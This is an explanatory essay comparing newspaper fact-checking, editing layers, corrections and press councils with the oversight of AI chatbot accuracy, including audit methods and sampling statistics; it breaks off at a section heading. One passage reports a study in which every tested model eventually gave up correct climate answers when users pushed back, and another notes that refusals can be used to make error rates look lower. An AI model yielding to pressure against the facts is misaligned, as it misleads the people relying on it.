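# What newsroom fact-checking, corrections and press councils can teach the oversight of AI accuracy

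## How newsrooms check facts, and how AI answers are produced

News organisations have tried for more than a century to keep false statements out of print, and to make amends when they fail. *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019) describes some early attempts. In 1913 the New York World opened a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play to root out fakers and reduce libel suits. By 1916 Sweden had a commission to mediate between the press and the public. Time magazine employed checkers from its first issue in 1923. Editors, fact-checkers, published corrections and complaints bodies are still the main tools.

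Many people now get their facts from AI answer systems such as ChatGPT, which combine a language model (software that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing) with search tools, instructions and filters. One in five people in Britain use AI to access news, according to a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom (reported in Ponsford 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). These systems make mistakes too. Their overseers could borrow methods from newsrooms, provided that those methods work and that AI systems have what the methods require.

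This section uses one invented example for both newsrooms and AI. A city council votes to raise the bus fare from $2.00 to $2.50, starting on 1 April. A reporter on the local paper writes that fares will rise by 50 percent on 1 March. The percentage and the date are both factual errors, meaning false statements that someone can check. The rise is 25 percent, and the council's resolution gives the correct date. Whether the story should have opened with angry passengers or with the transit agency's deficit is a question of emphasis, and people can disagree about it without getting any facts wrong. Porlezza recounts that Fred Berry made this distinction in a 1967 study of three San Francisco Bay Area dailies by counting misleading but correct statements separately as "subjective" errors. The distinction can be unclear. Later research found that reporters and their sources often disagree about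 whether a number is wrong when the data leave room for interpretation.

### The path of a news story

Reporters have the first chance to keep mistakes out, and at most newspapers they do most of the checking. Borel, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) call this the newspaper model in *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*. Under this model, the paper employs no separate checker, the journalist is responsible for the facts, and editors look for weak claims without verifying every line.

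The story goes from the reporter to an assigning editor. *A Hard Look at Times Editing in the Digital Era*, a February 2017 column by Liz Spayd, the New York Times' public editor, describes what happened next at a paper with an unusually large editing staff. The assigning editor, a "backfielder" in the paper's jargon, did the heaviest work: reframing the story, perhaps rewriting it, looking for holes, reviewing the sources and questioning facts. An editor in this position can hold the story and send the reporter back to do more reporting.

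A copy editor who had not worked on the story then read it for spelling, grammar, style and anything that looked off. This editor is the person most likely to catch the 50 percent error, because anyone who does the division can see it. The head of the copy desk then gave the story a quick final read. Routine stories were published after that, while bigger ones might also go to the news desk or the paper's top editors. Except for breaking news, most stories went through three editors, and those meant for the front page or a prominent place on the home page sometimes went through six or more.

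This arrangement is called layered editing. A text passes through several people in turn, each of whom can change it or stop it before publication. George Johnson, a veteran science journalist whom Borel and colleagues quote, compared it to a series of nets, where the second or third catches what slips through the first. It works only if the editors don't all miss the same errors. If three editors all take the reporter's word that the date was 1 March, none of them will catch a mistake in it.

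Someone has to open the council's resolution to catch the date. At a magazine, that would be the job of the fact-checking department, whose staff verify finished drafts they did not write. They check each statement against the reporter's source material and sometimes call the sources again. The checker usually recommends changes, and an editor decides whether the story runs. Many outlets have no such department. In the survey by Borel and colleagues, 34 percent of outlets covering science gave the work to designated fact-checkers and 15 percent gave it to copy editors, while the rest left it to some combination of journalists and editors.

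News stories are more likely to change after publication online than they were in print. The Daily Herald's *A story's route from reporter's notes to your eyes* describes how this works at a local newspaper. One editor checks the story for accuracy, balance and grammar, and a second looks at it before posting it. The reporter then adds material and the cycle starts again. Some stories go back and forth half a dozen times in a day, and each round can correct errors or introduce new ones.

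After the story is published, the transit agency, or a passenger who brought the wrong fare on 1 March, writes to the paper about the error. Under the correction norm, the professional rule that a publisher must openly acknowledge and repair its errors, the paper changes the text and tells readers that it has done so. Some papers have employed a person to receive such letters. The New York Times had a public editor until 2017. Margaret Sullivan, who took the post in 2012, estimated that about 500 responses came in a week, according to an oral history in the Columbia Journalism Review.

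If the newspaper won't change its position, the agency can in many countries complain to a press council. This is a body outside the newsroom, usually set up by the industry, that rules on complaints against publishers under a code. In AIPCE's *Self-regulation and self-regulatory press and media councils*, Europe's councils describe their rulings as moral statements. They publish the rulings and ask the outlet to do the same, but they don't impose fines. Throughout this process, a named person or organisation has editorial responsibility, which means being professionally and legally accountable for what is published.

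Few stories get all of this, and fewer do than before. The New York Times eliminated its copy desk in 2017 and The Texas Tribune laid off its own in August 2023, as Vento reports in *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*. Joe Kahn, then managing editor of the Times, said that the desk's duties would continue but conceded that there would be "fewer hands on each story on average" (Poynter, 2017). Merrill Perlman, who once ran the Times copy desks, told Vento that stories had lost a disinterested reader, since everyone who now works on a story has a stake in it. At NBC News Digital, five full-time copy editors and a weekend colleague cannot read everything on some days, according to NBCU Academy's *Copy Editors Are the Unsung Heroes of the Newsroom*. Porlezza notes that newsrooms in Switzerland and Italy do not divide reporters from editors in the Anglo-American way,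 and individual journalists usually answer for their own stories. A comparison between AI and "the newsroom" therefore depends a good deal on which newsroom is meant.

### The path of an AI answer

In mid-April, a passenger who missed the news asks a chatbot what the bus costs. ChatGPT, for example, may start a web search by itself when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's undated help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. If it does not search, the answer comes from the model alone, and the model's training text may well predate the new fare.

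If the system does search, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers. After the first results arrive, it may send narrower queries. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and the next might combine the name of a particular drug with the word "conference". For the bus, the first query might be the city's name and "bus fare", and a later one might look for the agency's price list.

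The language model then drafts an answer from the question, the retrieved pages and the company's standing instructions. It builds the text one fragment at a time, computing a probability for every fragment that could come next. The software selects one, usually with some randomness. If the search has found both the agency's new price list and an old travel guide that gives the fare as $2.00, the answer can give either the new fare or the old one, with a citation beside it.

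Companies commonly run further software over the question and the draft to block forbidden material, such as help with making weapons. These filters are not designed to catch a wrong bus fare. A company may also install an automated checker, usually another language model with search, that judges whether the statements in a text are supported. It might catch the error by comparing the $2.00 in the draft with the agency's price list before the passenger sees the answer. This checker is the closest equivalent in the process to a copy editor or fact-checker. The answer reaches the passenger within seconds or minutes.

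People at AI companies work on accuracy in advance, for all answers at once, by training the model, writing its instructions and testing it. None of them can hold back a particular answer, such as the one about the bus, before the user sees it.

### Where the paths part

The passenger is therefore the first person to read the answer. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open a cited source and check whether it supports the answer. This advice is sound, but it gives the fact-checker's job to the person least equipped for it. Most people probably don't follow it. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

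A chatbot's answer carries a company's brand but no editor's name, although a named editor can check machine-written text before it is published. The trade site Disrupts labels its article *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* as an AI assistant's draft that its editorial director, identified by name, fact-checked, edited and signed off. The label doesn't prove that the checking was good, but readers who find a mistake know who is responsible.

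The chatbot also wrote its answer for this passenger alone. OpenAI explains that a user's approximate location and details stored from earlier conversations can shape the search, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may trigger a search for vegan ones. What the user says during the conversation can also change the answer. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report in which researchers repeatedly disagreed with correct answers about climate change from fifteen models. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) reports that every model eventually agreed with a user's mistaken view. Because the researchers applied repeated pressure, the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. It does suggest that a passenger who is sure the fare is still $2.00 might get the chatbot to agree.

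Errors are harder to find afterwards when an answer has only one reader. Thousands of people see the newspaper's wrong date, including the transit agency's own staff, and one of them is likely to complain. Only the person who asked sees the chatbot's wrong fare, and they are unlikely to notice the mistake because they asked in order to learn the fare.

The next passenger may get a different figure, because drafting has a random element and because the search results or the model may have changed. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff of the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, as in the bus-fare example, and a handful of cases showed clear inconsistency. Google DeepMind's Humanity's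 First Exam tests for the same weakness with questions that people find easy. The top model answered 92.4 percent of them correctly every time, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. That score is high, but it still means that one correct answer on Monday is weak evidence about Tuesday's answer. Approving a chatbot's answer therefore settles much less than approving a newspaper story, because the next user may get a different answer, while every newspaper reader sees the text the editor approved.

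### Preventing, repairing and punishing

Oversight can prevent an error, repair it, or sanction the publisher for it, and these are easily confused. The copy editor who corrects the 50 percent figure prevents an error. A correction on 3 March repairs the record, but too late for the passenger who read the story on 1 March and never went back to it. A press council that finds against the paper in June neither prevents nor repairs the error about the bus fare. Its ruling is a mild sanction, which reduces errors only if editors take more care afterwards, and whether they do needs separate evidence.

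The same is true of AI. A company might change its system so that nobody gets the $2.00 answer again, but never tell the people who already have it. A regulator might fine the company while the system keeps giving the wrong answer. Publishing a true account on the web doesn't fix the problem by itself either. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims in circulation, and several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had published articles about those images and claims.

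The questions for any newsroom practice are therefore whether it reduces errors in news, how it does so, and whether an AI answer system has the means to do the same. The copy editor catches the percentage because she did not write the sentence, reads it before publication and has the authority to change it. An automated checker can also read an answer before it is released, and a company can give it the power to block a draft. It is much less clear whether the checker counts as a separate reader, since it may be the same kind of model as the one that wrote the answer.

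Evidence about newsrooms stays relevant for a long time. Across the main studies that Porlezza lists, from 1936 to 2012, the share of stories with errors stayed between 41 and 61 percent, so an old study can still be informative, though it may describe a paper that no longer has a copy desk. Findings about AI become outdated within months. In February 2025 the BBC found significant problems in 51 percent of AI assistants' answers to questions about its news. A later study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public broadcasters, put the figure at 37 percent, according to ASIS International. When the EBU (2025) published that study in October, it noted some improvement but said that levels of error were still high. Both figures describe the products of 2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind them.

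## Measuring how often the text is wrong

A newsroom that adds an editor, or an AI company that adds an automated checker, needs to count errors before and after to learn whether they have become rarer. Complaints and corrections give a poor count. Newspapers correct only about 3 percent of their errors, according to Jonathan Stray, a journalist who reviewed the research on news accuracy, and a chatbot's mistake may never reach anyone who could recognise it. Researchers therefore use accuracy audits, in which they sample published text and have someone other than its author judge how much of it is wrong. They have audited newspapers since 1936 and AI assistants for only a few years, so the method's weaknesses are best known from newspapers.

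### Asking the people in the story

Mitchell Charnley, a journalism professor at the University of Minnesota, ran the first audit. He clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies, mailed each one to people named in it and asked what was wrong. Some questions were objective, such as whether the paper had misspelled a name, and others were subjective, such as whether it had taken a comment out of context (Poynter, 2012). These people knew things about the story that ordinary readers did not. A transit official who received the bus-fare story, for example, would see at once that the 50 percent and the 1 March were both wrong.

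Charnley got 591 items back, and the people who replied reported errors in 46 percent of them. Later researchers kept his method, partly because it is simple and partly because it let them compare their results with his. Stray reproduces the main results from a 2005 study by Scott Maier:

| Year | Stories returned | Errors per story | Stories with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 591 | 0.77 | 46% |
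| 1965 | 143 | 0.86 | 41% |
| 1967 | 270 | 1.52 | 54% |
| 1968 | 332 | 1.17 | 60% |
| 1974 | 267 | 1.12 | 52% |
| 1980 | 270 | 0.91 | 47% |
| 1999 | 286 | 1.13 | 55% |
| 2005 | 3,287 | 1.36 | 61% |

Most of these percentages combine factual errors with complaints about emphasis, omission or tone. Maier reported the two separately in the 2005 study, which is by far the largest. It covered 14 American newspapers, and sources found some kind of error in 61 percent of the stories and a factual error in 48 percent.

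Even the 48 percent includes some doubtful cases. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) lists the American errors by type. Sources said 12.9 percent of stories had a wrong number and 2.2 percent had a wrong date, so the bus story's bad percentage is a common kind of mistake and its bad date a rare one. The largest categories were misquotation, at 21 percent, and inaccurate headlines, at 14.7 percent. Both are harder to settle, because a council member who regrets a remark may call an accurate quotation a misquotation, and whether a headline is wrong or merely unwelcome can be a matter of opinion.

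In 2008 Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey with five regional newspapers in Switzerland and five in Italy. The response rates mattered as much as the error rates. The last column below shows the lowest and highest the result could be, if none or all of the unreturned stories contained a factual error.

| Country | Stories sent | Returned | Returned stories with a factual error | Possible range for all stories sent |
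|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,800 | 68% | 48% | 33–65% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 30–80% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 15% | 52% | 8–93% |

The extremes are unlikely, but nobody knows where in the range the true error rate lies. People with a grievance may be more likely to reply than people who found nothing wrong, which would push the reported rates up. The Italian result is close to uninformative, and Porlezza and colleagues call it exploratory. Following up brings in more replies. The American researchers sent an email invitation, a reminder postcard and up to three questionnaires, while the European team had time for only one reminder.

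The gap between the Swiss and American papers is too large to be chance, yet Porlezza and colleagues decline to conclude that Swiss papers are less accurate. Swiss sources rated the factual errors they found as milder (2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 2.8 in the United States), so they may have reported smaller errors. The lack of separate editors in Swiss newsrooms could also explain some of the gap, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

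### When the reporter disagrees

Most early audits relied on sources alone to judge whether a story was wrong. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, also asked the reporters. He spent four weeks in 1980 at the San Jose Mercury and the San Jose News, mailed nearly all their bylined local stories to sources, and then asked the 47 reporters who had written the 270 returned stories about them.

Leaving headlines aside, the sources had alleged 200 errors. The reporters disputed 78 percent of them. They accepted 46 percent of the 84 claims about facts, spellings and numbers, but only 5 percent of the 116 claims about omissions, misquotations and emphasis. (Tillinghast had moved misquotations out of the factual group after looking at individual complaints and finding that most turned on judgment.)

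The error rate depends heavily on who judges the errors. If no story had more than one factual error, the sources' 84 claims would put such errors in 31 percent of the 270 stories, while the 39 or so claims that reporters accepted would put them in 14 percent. Reporters accepted about 44 errors of all kinds, which can have appeared in at most 44 stories, or 16 percent. Tillinghast confuses a share of claims with a share of stories when writing that even reporters admit to mistakes in two of every ten stories.

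Reporters are not neutral judges of their own errors either. Those over 35 accepted 40 percent of sources' claims that they had made a mistake, while younger reporters accepted only 14 percent. If the sources had simply been wrong, the reporter's age should not have mattered so much. Tillinghast took the difference as a sign that there were more errors than reporters would admit.

Sources can also misjudge a story's accuracy. William Blankenburg, who ran the 1968 audit, found that they are less critical of reporters they know personally. They are also unlikely to report an error they caused. In the American survey, they blamed a source's misinformation for about 1 percent of the faulty stories and the reporter's lack of understanding for 26 percent.

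A checker with no part in the story would avoid both problems. Porlezza and colleagues describe a 2009 Irish study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, again about half, though the sample is small. Errors of some kind seem to have been common in newspapers, but "half of all stories" includes many small errors, and it is probably too high for factual errors at the San Jose papers.

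In 1979 Kocher and Shaw proposed replacing the human source with an official record chosen in advance. For the bus fare, that would be the council's resolution. The method works well where such a record exists, but Porlezza and colleagues point out that most of what a news story reports does not appear in one.

### Audits of AI assistants

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes one of the largest audits of AI answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Then 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context,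 the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. This figure, the study's best known, covers more than factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers. An answer could give the right bus fare and still be counted if it linked to a page that did not mention the fare. The closest figure to a factual error rate is 20 percent, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems, including altered or invented quotations. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18 and 22 percent. Gemini's overall rate of significant issues, 76 percent, was far higher than the others' because 72 percent of its answers had significant sourcing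 issues.

Outdated information, as in the bus-fare example, was among the most common accuracy problems. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but weeks later ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in answer to at least one broadcaster. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

Like Charnley's sources, the EBU's judges had both relevant knowledge and a stake in the result. They knew their own organisations' reporting well enough to tell when an assistant had distorted it, but their employers lose readers to these assistants and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Project teams reviewed every significant issue the journalists had flagged to check whether the evidence supported it. Such a review can remove false alarms, but it won't find errors that the first judge missed.

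NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that the broadcaster wrote with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They based each question on a false story that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. A year earlier, a similar NewsGuard test found that the French assistant Le Chat repeated falsehoods 37 percent of the time (Euronews, 2025). The contrast is encouraging, but the two tests used different questions and a different mix of products.

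Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on current news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots did worse in Hindi. One likely reason is that they relied on English-language sources even for news from elsewhere. Nine of the ten sites they cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. An audit in English alone would have missed the weaker results in Hindi. None of the newer tests repeats the EBU's design, so they don't show how far its 20 percent figure has fallen.

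### Why 48 percent and 20 percent don't compare

The figures for newspapers and AI assistants are not a sound basis for comparing their accuracy. Comparing the newspapers' 48 percent with the assistants' 20 percent would make AI look more than twice as accurate, but comparing how often reviewers found a problem of any kind would make AI look worse. Sources found one in 61 percent of newspaper stories, while the EBU's journalists found one in 81 percent of AI answers when they included minor issues.

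One reason is length, because a text that makes more statements has more chances to get one wrong. In San Jose, sources found errors in 40 percent of stories shorter than ten column inches and in 63 percent of those longer than twenty. Suppose that a newspaper and a chatbot each get 2 percent of their statements wrong, and that the errors fall at random. A story with 30 statements would have a 45 percent chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 10 statements would have an 18 percent chance. These figures are close to the published 48 and 20 percent, even though the newspaper and the chatbot in this example are equally accurate.

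The threshold also differs. Maier's 48 percent includes any factual error a source reported, even a misspelled word the source rated as trivial, while the EBU's 20 percent includes only inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader. The judges differ too, as people written about in a story may notice errors a journalist would miss and may object to things a journalist would accept.

Finally, the newspaper audits sampled whatever local reporters had written that week, while the EBU chose 30 questions on world news that most of its members had covered. The choice of questions strongly affects the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup games had a significant issue, compared with 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Newspaper error rates also vary by subject. In earlier studies that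 Tillinghast reviewed, general news had 0.75 to 1.5 errors per story, while specialised subjects such as science had 2.16 to 6.2.

A fair comparison would require journalists and chatbots to write texts of the same length about the same events, and judges who did not know which were which. Most oversight does not need this, because a company or regulator mainly needs to know whether a given system is improving, which it can learn by repeating the same audit.

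### How many answers to check

Suppose an auditor draws 400 answers at random from those a chatbot gave last month, and judges find that 80 of them, or 20 percent, contain a factual error. Another random 400 would give a slightly different figure. The usual margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.039,

or about 4 percentage points either way. The true rate is probably between 16 and 24 percent. The margin hardly depends on how many answers the chatbot gives in total, so 400 is as good a sample from ten million answers as from ten thousand.

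Detecting a change takes more. Say the company installs an automated checker, and a second sample of 400 has an error rate of 15 percent. Both samples are uncertain, and the margin on the difference between them is about 5.3 points. A fall of 5 points could therefore be luck. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 20 to 15 percent, the auditor needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

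answers before the change and another 900 after it. The 0.84 in this formula comes from the 80 percent chance, and a more cautious auditor would use a larger number. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many answers.

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists judged AI assistants' answers to 100 news questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The EBU compares 362 answers from that round with 237 that the BBC judged in 2025. The share with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent. That drop has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, but this 6-point drop could be chance because its margin of error is about 7 points. The questions also changed between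 rounds, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, so even the larger drop doesn't cleanly measure progress.

Stray proposed that newsrooms make such audits routine by checking two random stories a day. For a paper that publishes 1,000 stories a month, he put the margin of error on a monthly sample of 60 at about 10 percentage points, though the standard formula gives 12. In his hypothetical example, a newsroom's error rate falls from 50 to 35 percent over a year. Comparing two single months would not reliably show even a fall that large, but comparing two quarters, with 180 stories each, would. An AI company could check far more than two answers a day, so it has less excuse for not knowing its error rate.

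Rare errors are the hardest to measure this way. If a sample of 400 answers contains no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 400, or 0.75 percent. At that rate, a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would give 7,500 dangerous ones. An auditor who cares about medical doses or voting deadlines should take a separate, larger sample of questions on those subjects, because the general sample may include only a few.

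### Choosing the questions, the judge and the scale

Charnley could buy every newspaper he wanted to audit, but only the AI company has the full record of what its chatbot told people. A random sample of real answers therefore has to come from the company or an auditor with access to its records. Outsiders have to write their own questions and hope that they resemble what people ask. The EBU's use of real searches is a reasonable substitute. NewsGuard's questions test how a system handles falsehoods that someone is actively spreading. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, DeepSeek cited an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik and claimed that more than a third of the population had. A high failure rate on such questions is worth knowing about, but it doesn't mean that the system is wrong equally often on everyday questions,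 such as those about bus fares.

Auditors should also test a chatbot in more than one language, because its error rate can differ between them. Euronews reports that the newspaper Les Echos found Le Chat repeated false information about France and the Macrons 58 percent of the time in English and 31 percent in French.

Auditors also have to decide how to count refusals. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the EBU. If a chatbot refuses 31 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the others wrong, its error rate is 10 percent of the questions but 14 percent of the answers. A company could lower the first figure by making the chatbot refuse more often. Publishing separate shares for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals is safer.

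Answers to many practical questions are best checked against an official record, as Kocher and Shaw proposed. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, and its collaborators generated more than 22,000 questions that citizens might ask, such as how to apply for a benefit, and compared chatbots' answers with the government's guidance on gov.uk. This method suits questions about rules, prices and dates, but it would not have helped much with the EBU's question about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

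Where there is no record, people have to judge, and they may disagree more than expected. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a computing study in which 28 graders who shared a set of marking rules showed almost no agreement with each other, and were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. Checking a fare against a price list is surely easier than grading a program, but an auditor should test this instead of assuming it. Two people can judge the same hundred answers separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and the auditor can publish how often the first two agreed.

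An unreliable judge also makes improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the judge misses 20 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct answers. If the true error rate is 20 percent, the two kinds of mistake cancel out and the measured rate is also 20 percent. If the true rate then falls to 15 percent, the measured rate falls only to 16.25 percent. Detecting this drop of 3.75 points instead of 5 takes about 1,650 answers in each round instead of 900. An auditor can estimate a judge's miss rate by planting known errors in some of the answers. The same applies to an automated judge, which is attractive because human review is slow. The EBU concedes that its own method relies too heavily on journalists to run often.

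The severity scale should measure how an error affects the reader. Maier and his successors asked sources to rate each error from 1 to 7, and Swiss sources gave wrong names the highest average rating, 3.6. That is understandable because the name was often their own, but a passenger would care more about a wrong fare. The EBU's scale is better in this respect because it is based on whether the reader could be materially misled. Its examples show that a small change of wording can be enough. Gemini's answer to the BBC was that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the new law covered only their sale and supply. Perplexity's answer to Czech Radio was that the law prohibits surrogacy in Czechia, but the law neither forbids nor permits it. An auditor could add a higher level for errors that would lead someone to lose money, miss a deadline or come to harm, and report each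 level separately so that many minor errors don't outweigh a serious one.

### Asking the same question again

Because a chatbot's answers vary, a single error rate does not show how consistent it is. Suppose two chatbots are each right 90 percent of the time. The first is always right about 90 percent of questions and always wrong about the rest, while the second has a 90 percent chance of being right each time it answers any question. If each question is asked four times, the first gets all four answers right for 90 percent of the questions, and the second does so for only about 66 percent (0.9 to the fourth power). They also need different remedies. The first has gaps in its knowledge that its developers can look for. The second can usually find the right answer, so comparing several drafts before replying might help.

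*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), put 18 models repeatedly through 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant correctly on every repeat, the average for those five dropped to 85.8 percent. All five answered at least one question in every group correctly at least once, so they were not simply unable to do the tasks.

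Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, which makes the test harder than a random set of easy questions. Visual tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, produced 73 percent of the wrong answers. These numbers therefore don't measure how often chatbots get the news wrong, but the result still matters for audits, because a model that scores 97 percent on one try can be noticeably less dependable than that figure suggests. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a similar gap in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Their accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while their reliability improved only a little.

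In its daily tests of chatbots, Full Fact scored whether answers were accurate and current, acknowledged uncertainty, and stayed the same over time and when the question was reworded. Several models described rules that apply in only one of the United Kingdom's four nations as if they applied everywhere, an error that would have been easy to miss with a simpler scoring sheet. Such an answer can be right for a reader in England but wrong for one in Scotland, so a judge has to know where the reader lives to score it.

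Asking 40 questions ten times each gives a less precise overall estimate than asking 400 different questions once, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will tend to get it wrong again. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.3, the 400 repeated answers carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4 percentage points to 7.5. The EBU's 2,709 answers also came from only 30 questions, so they give a good picture of how assistants handled those questions but a much rougher one of how they handle news in general. With a limited budget, it makes sense to ask most questions once and repeat a smaller random set to measure consistency.

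Reusing questions is more efficient for comparing two versions of a system. If an update fixes 8 percent of the answers and breaks 3 percent, the error rate falls by 5 points. An auditor who puts the same questions to both versions then needs about 340 questions, instead of 900 new ones for each version. The judges have to look up the correct answers again for each round, because details such as bus fares can change. The auditor should also keep the questions secret and replace some of them regularly, or the company may fix little beyond those 340 answers.

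## Checking a text before publication: what editors and fact-checkers catch

Audits count the errors that reached readers, but the errors that editors and fact-checkers remove are harder to count because they never appear in print. Checking at Der Spiegel, a German news weekly, is unusually well documented. The magazine has published its checking rules and a long report on its worst failure, and a thesis writer at the University of Hamburg once counted its corrections. Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010) puts the magazine's checking and research staff at about eighty full-time jobs.

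### Line by line

The department grew out of the magazine's archive. When an archivist pointed out a serious error in an article that had already appeared, the publisher, Rudolf Augstein, gruffly replied that the archive should check earlier in future. Hauke Janssen, who later ran the department, describes the modern procedure in *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*. It starts when an editor has finished with the manuscript and a page proof goes to a checker who specialises in the subject. Applied to the invented bus-fare story, in which the reporter got the percentage and the date wrong, it would go like this:

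1. The checker underlines every statement that someone could verify, such as the old fare, the new fare, the 50 percent, the date and the council's vote.
2. She looks up each one, preferably in a different and more accurate source than the reporter used. Janssen recommends original documents over press releases and summaries, so she would open the council's resolution.
3. She marks each statement as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, using signs that the whole department shares. Corrections go in the margin in red, with their source.
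4. She goes through the proof with the reporter and raises every contradiction and every statement she could not verify. She ticks the corrections that the reporter accepts and marks the others "n.ü.", for not accepted.
5. The reporter changes the text. The checker then checks the changes, along with anything else that has changed in the meantime.

If time is short, the checker starts with times and dates, contradictions within the text, names and job titles, quotations, and the age and reliability of the sources. For online stories, the team may have only about 30 minutes, according to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*. A rushed checker would probably still catch both errors in the bus story, because the date is near the top of the list and a rise from $2.00 to $2.50 contradicts the stated 50 percent. But the list favours statements that are quick to look up, which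 are not always the ones that do the most harm when wrong.

The New Yorker, which had sixteen checkers in 2010, goes further in checking with sources. Peter Canby, the head of its checking department, explains in Netzwerk Recherche's *Fact-Checking* that writers must hand over their notebooks, tapes, transcripts and sources' telephone numbers, and that checkers then call the sources. They go over the substance of a quotation without reading it out, so that the source can fix a factual mistake but cannot rewrite the interview. At Der Spiegel, a checker needed the author's permission to contact a source who was also the subject of the article. Janssen adds that in practice checkers often spoke to sources. A spokesman later told the Wall Street Journal, however, that the process did not include contacting the subjects of articles.

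Both magazines are exceptional. In a 2006 survey of 259 German newsrooms, only six had a department that checked their stories for accuracy.

### Errors removed and errors left

The 2008 Hamburg thesis counted 1,153 corrections by the checkers in a single issue of Der Spiegel. Apart from spelling and style, the checkers corrected 449 mistakes and 400 imprecise passages, and the thesis rated more than 85 percent of these as relevant or very relevant.

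This is good evidence that the checkers were useful, because they found hundreds of mistakes after editors had already worked on the articles. It also suggests that editors who read for structure and sense miss many factual errors, even at a magazine with plenty of staff.

We can't tell from the count of 449 caught errors how many the checkers missed. If they missed 50, their miss rate (the share of errors present that a checker fails to catch) was 50 out of 499, or 10 percent. If they missed another 449, it was 50 percent. The thesis is compatible with either figure. To find the actual rate, someone would have had to check the printed issue again.

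Some mistakes still get through. Canby says a typical issue of The New Yorker has one or two small ones, although these can only be the ones that somebody noticed. *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the report of a commission that Der Spiegel set up after a scandal, gives two examples of errors the magazine published. A cover story on the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg described an Italian woman watching the smoke and police vehicles from her hotel room on the night of the riots. She had already gone home to Genoa, and her room had faced a closed courtyard. Another article contrasted a Taliban execution with a football match "in the same stadium" years later, but the two events took place in different stadiums about 750 metres apart.

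A large number of corrections might also mean that writers have become careless because they know someone will check their work. Bertram Weiß, a journalist who helped to plan the conference behind the Netzwerk Recherche volume, listed this among the unanswered questions about fact-checking. Several Spiegel checkers told the commission that it happened. One said that some editors worked sloppily and used the department to make badly researched stories printable, and another knew of "two or three people" who would have no chance in the profession without it. If they were right, some of the 449 mistakes were made only because the department existed, and it prevented fewer errors than it corrected.

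### When papers cut or move their editors

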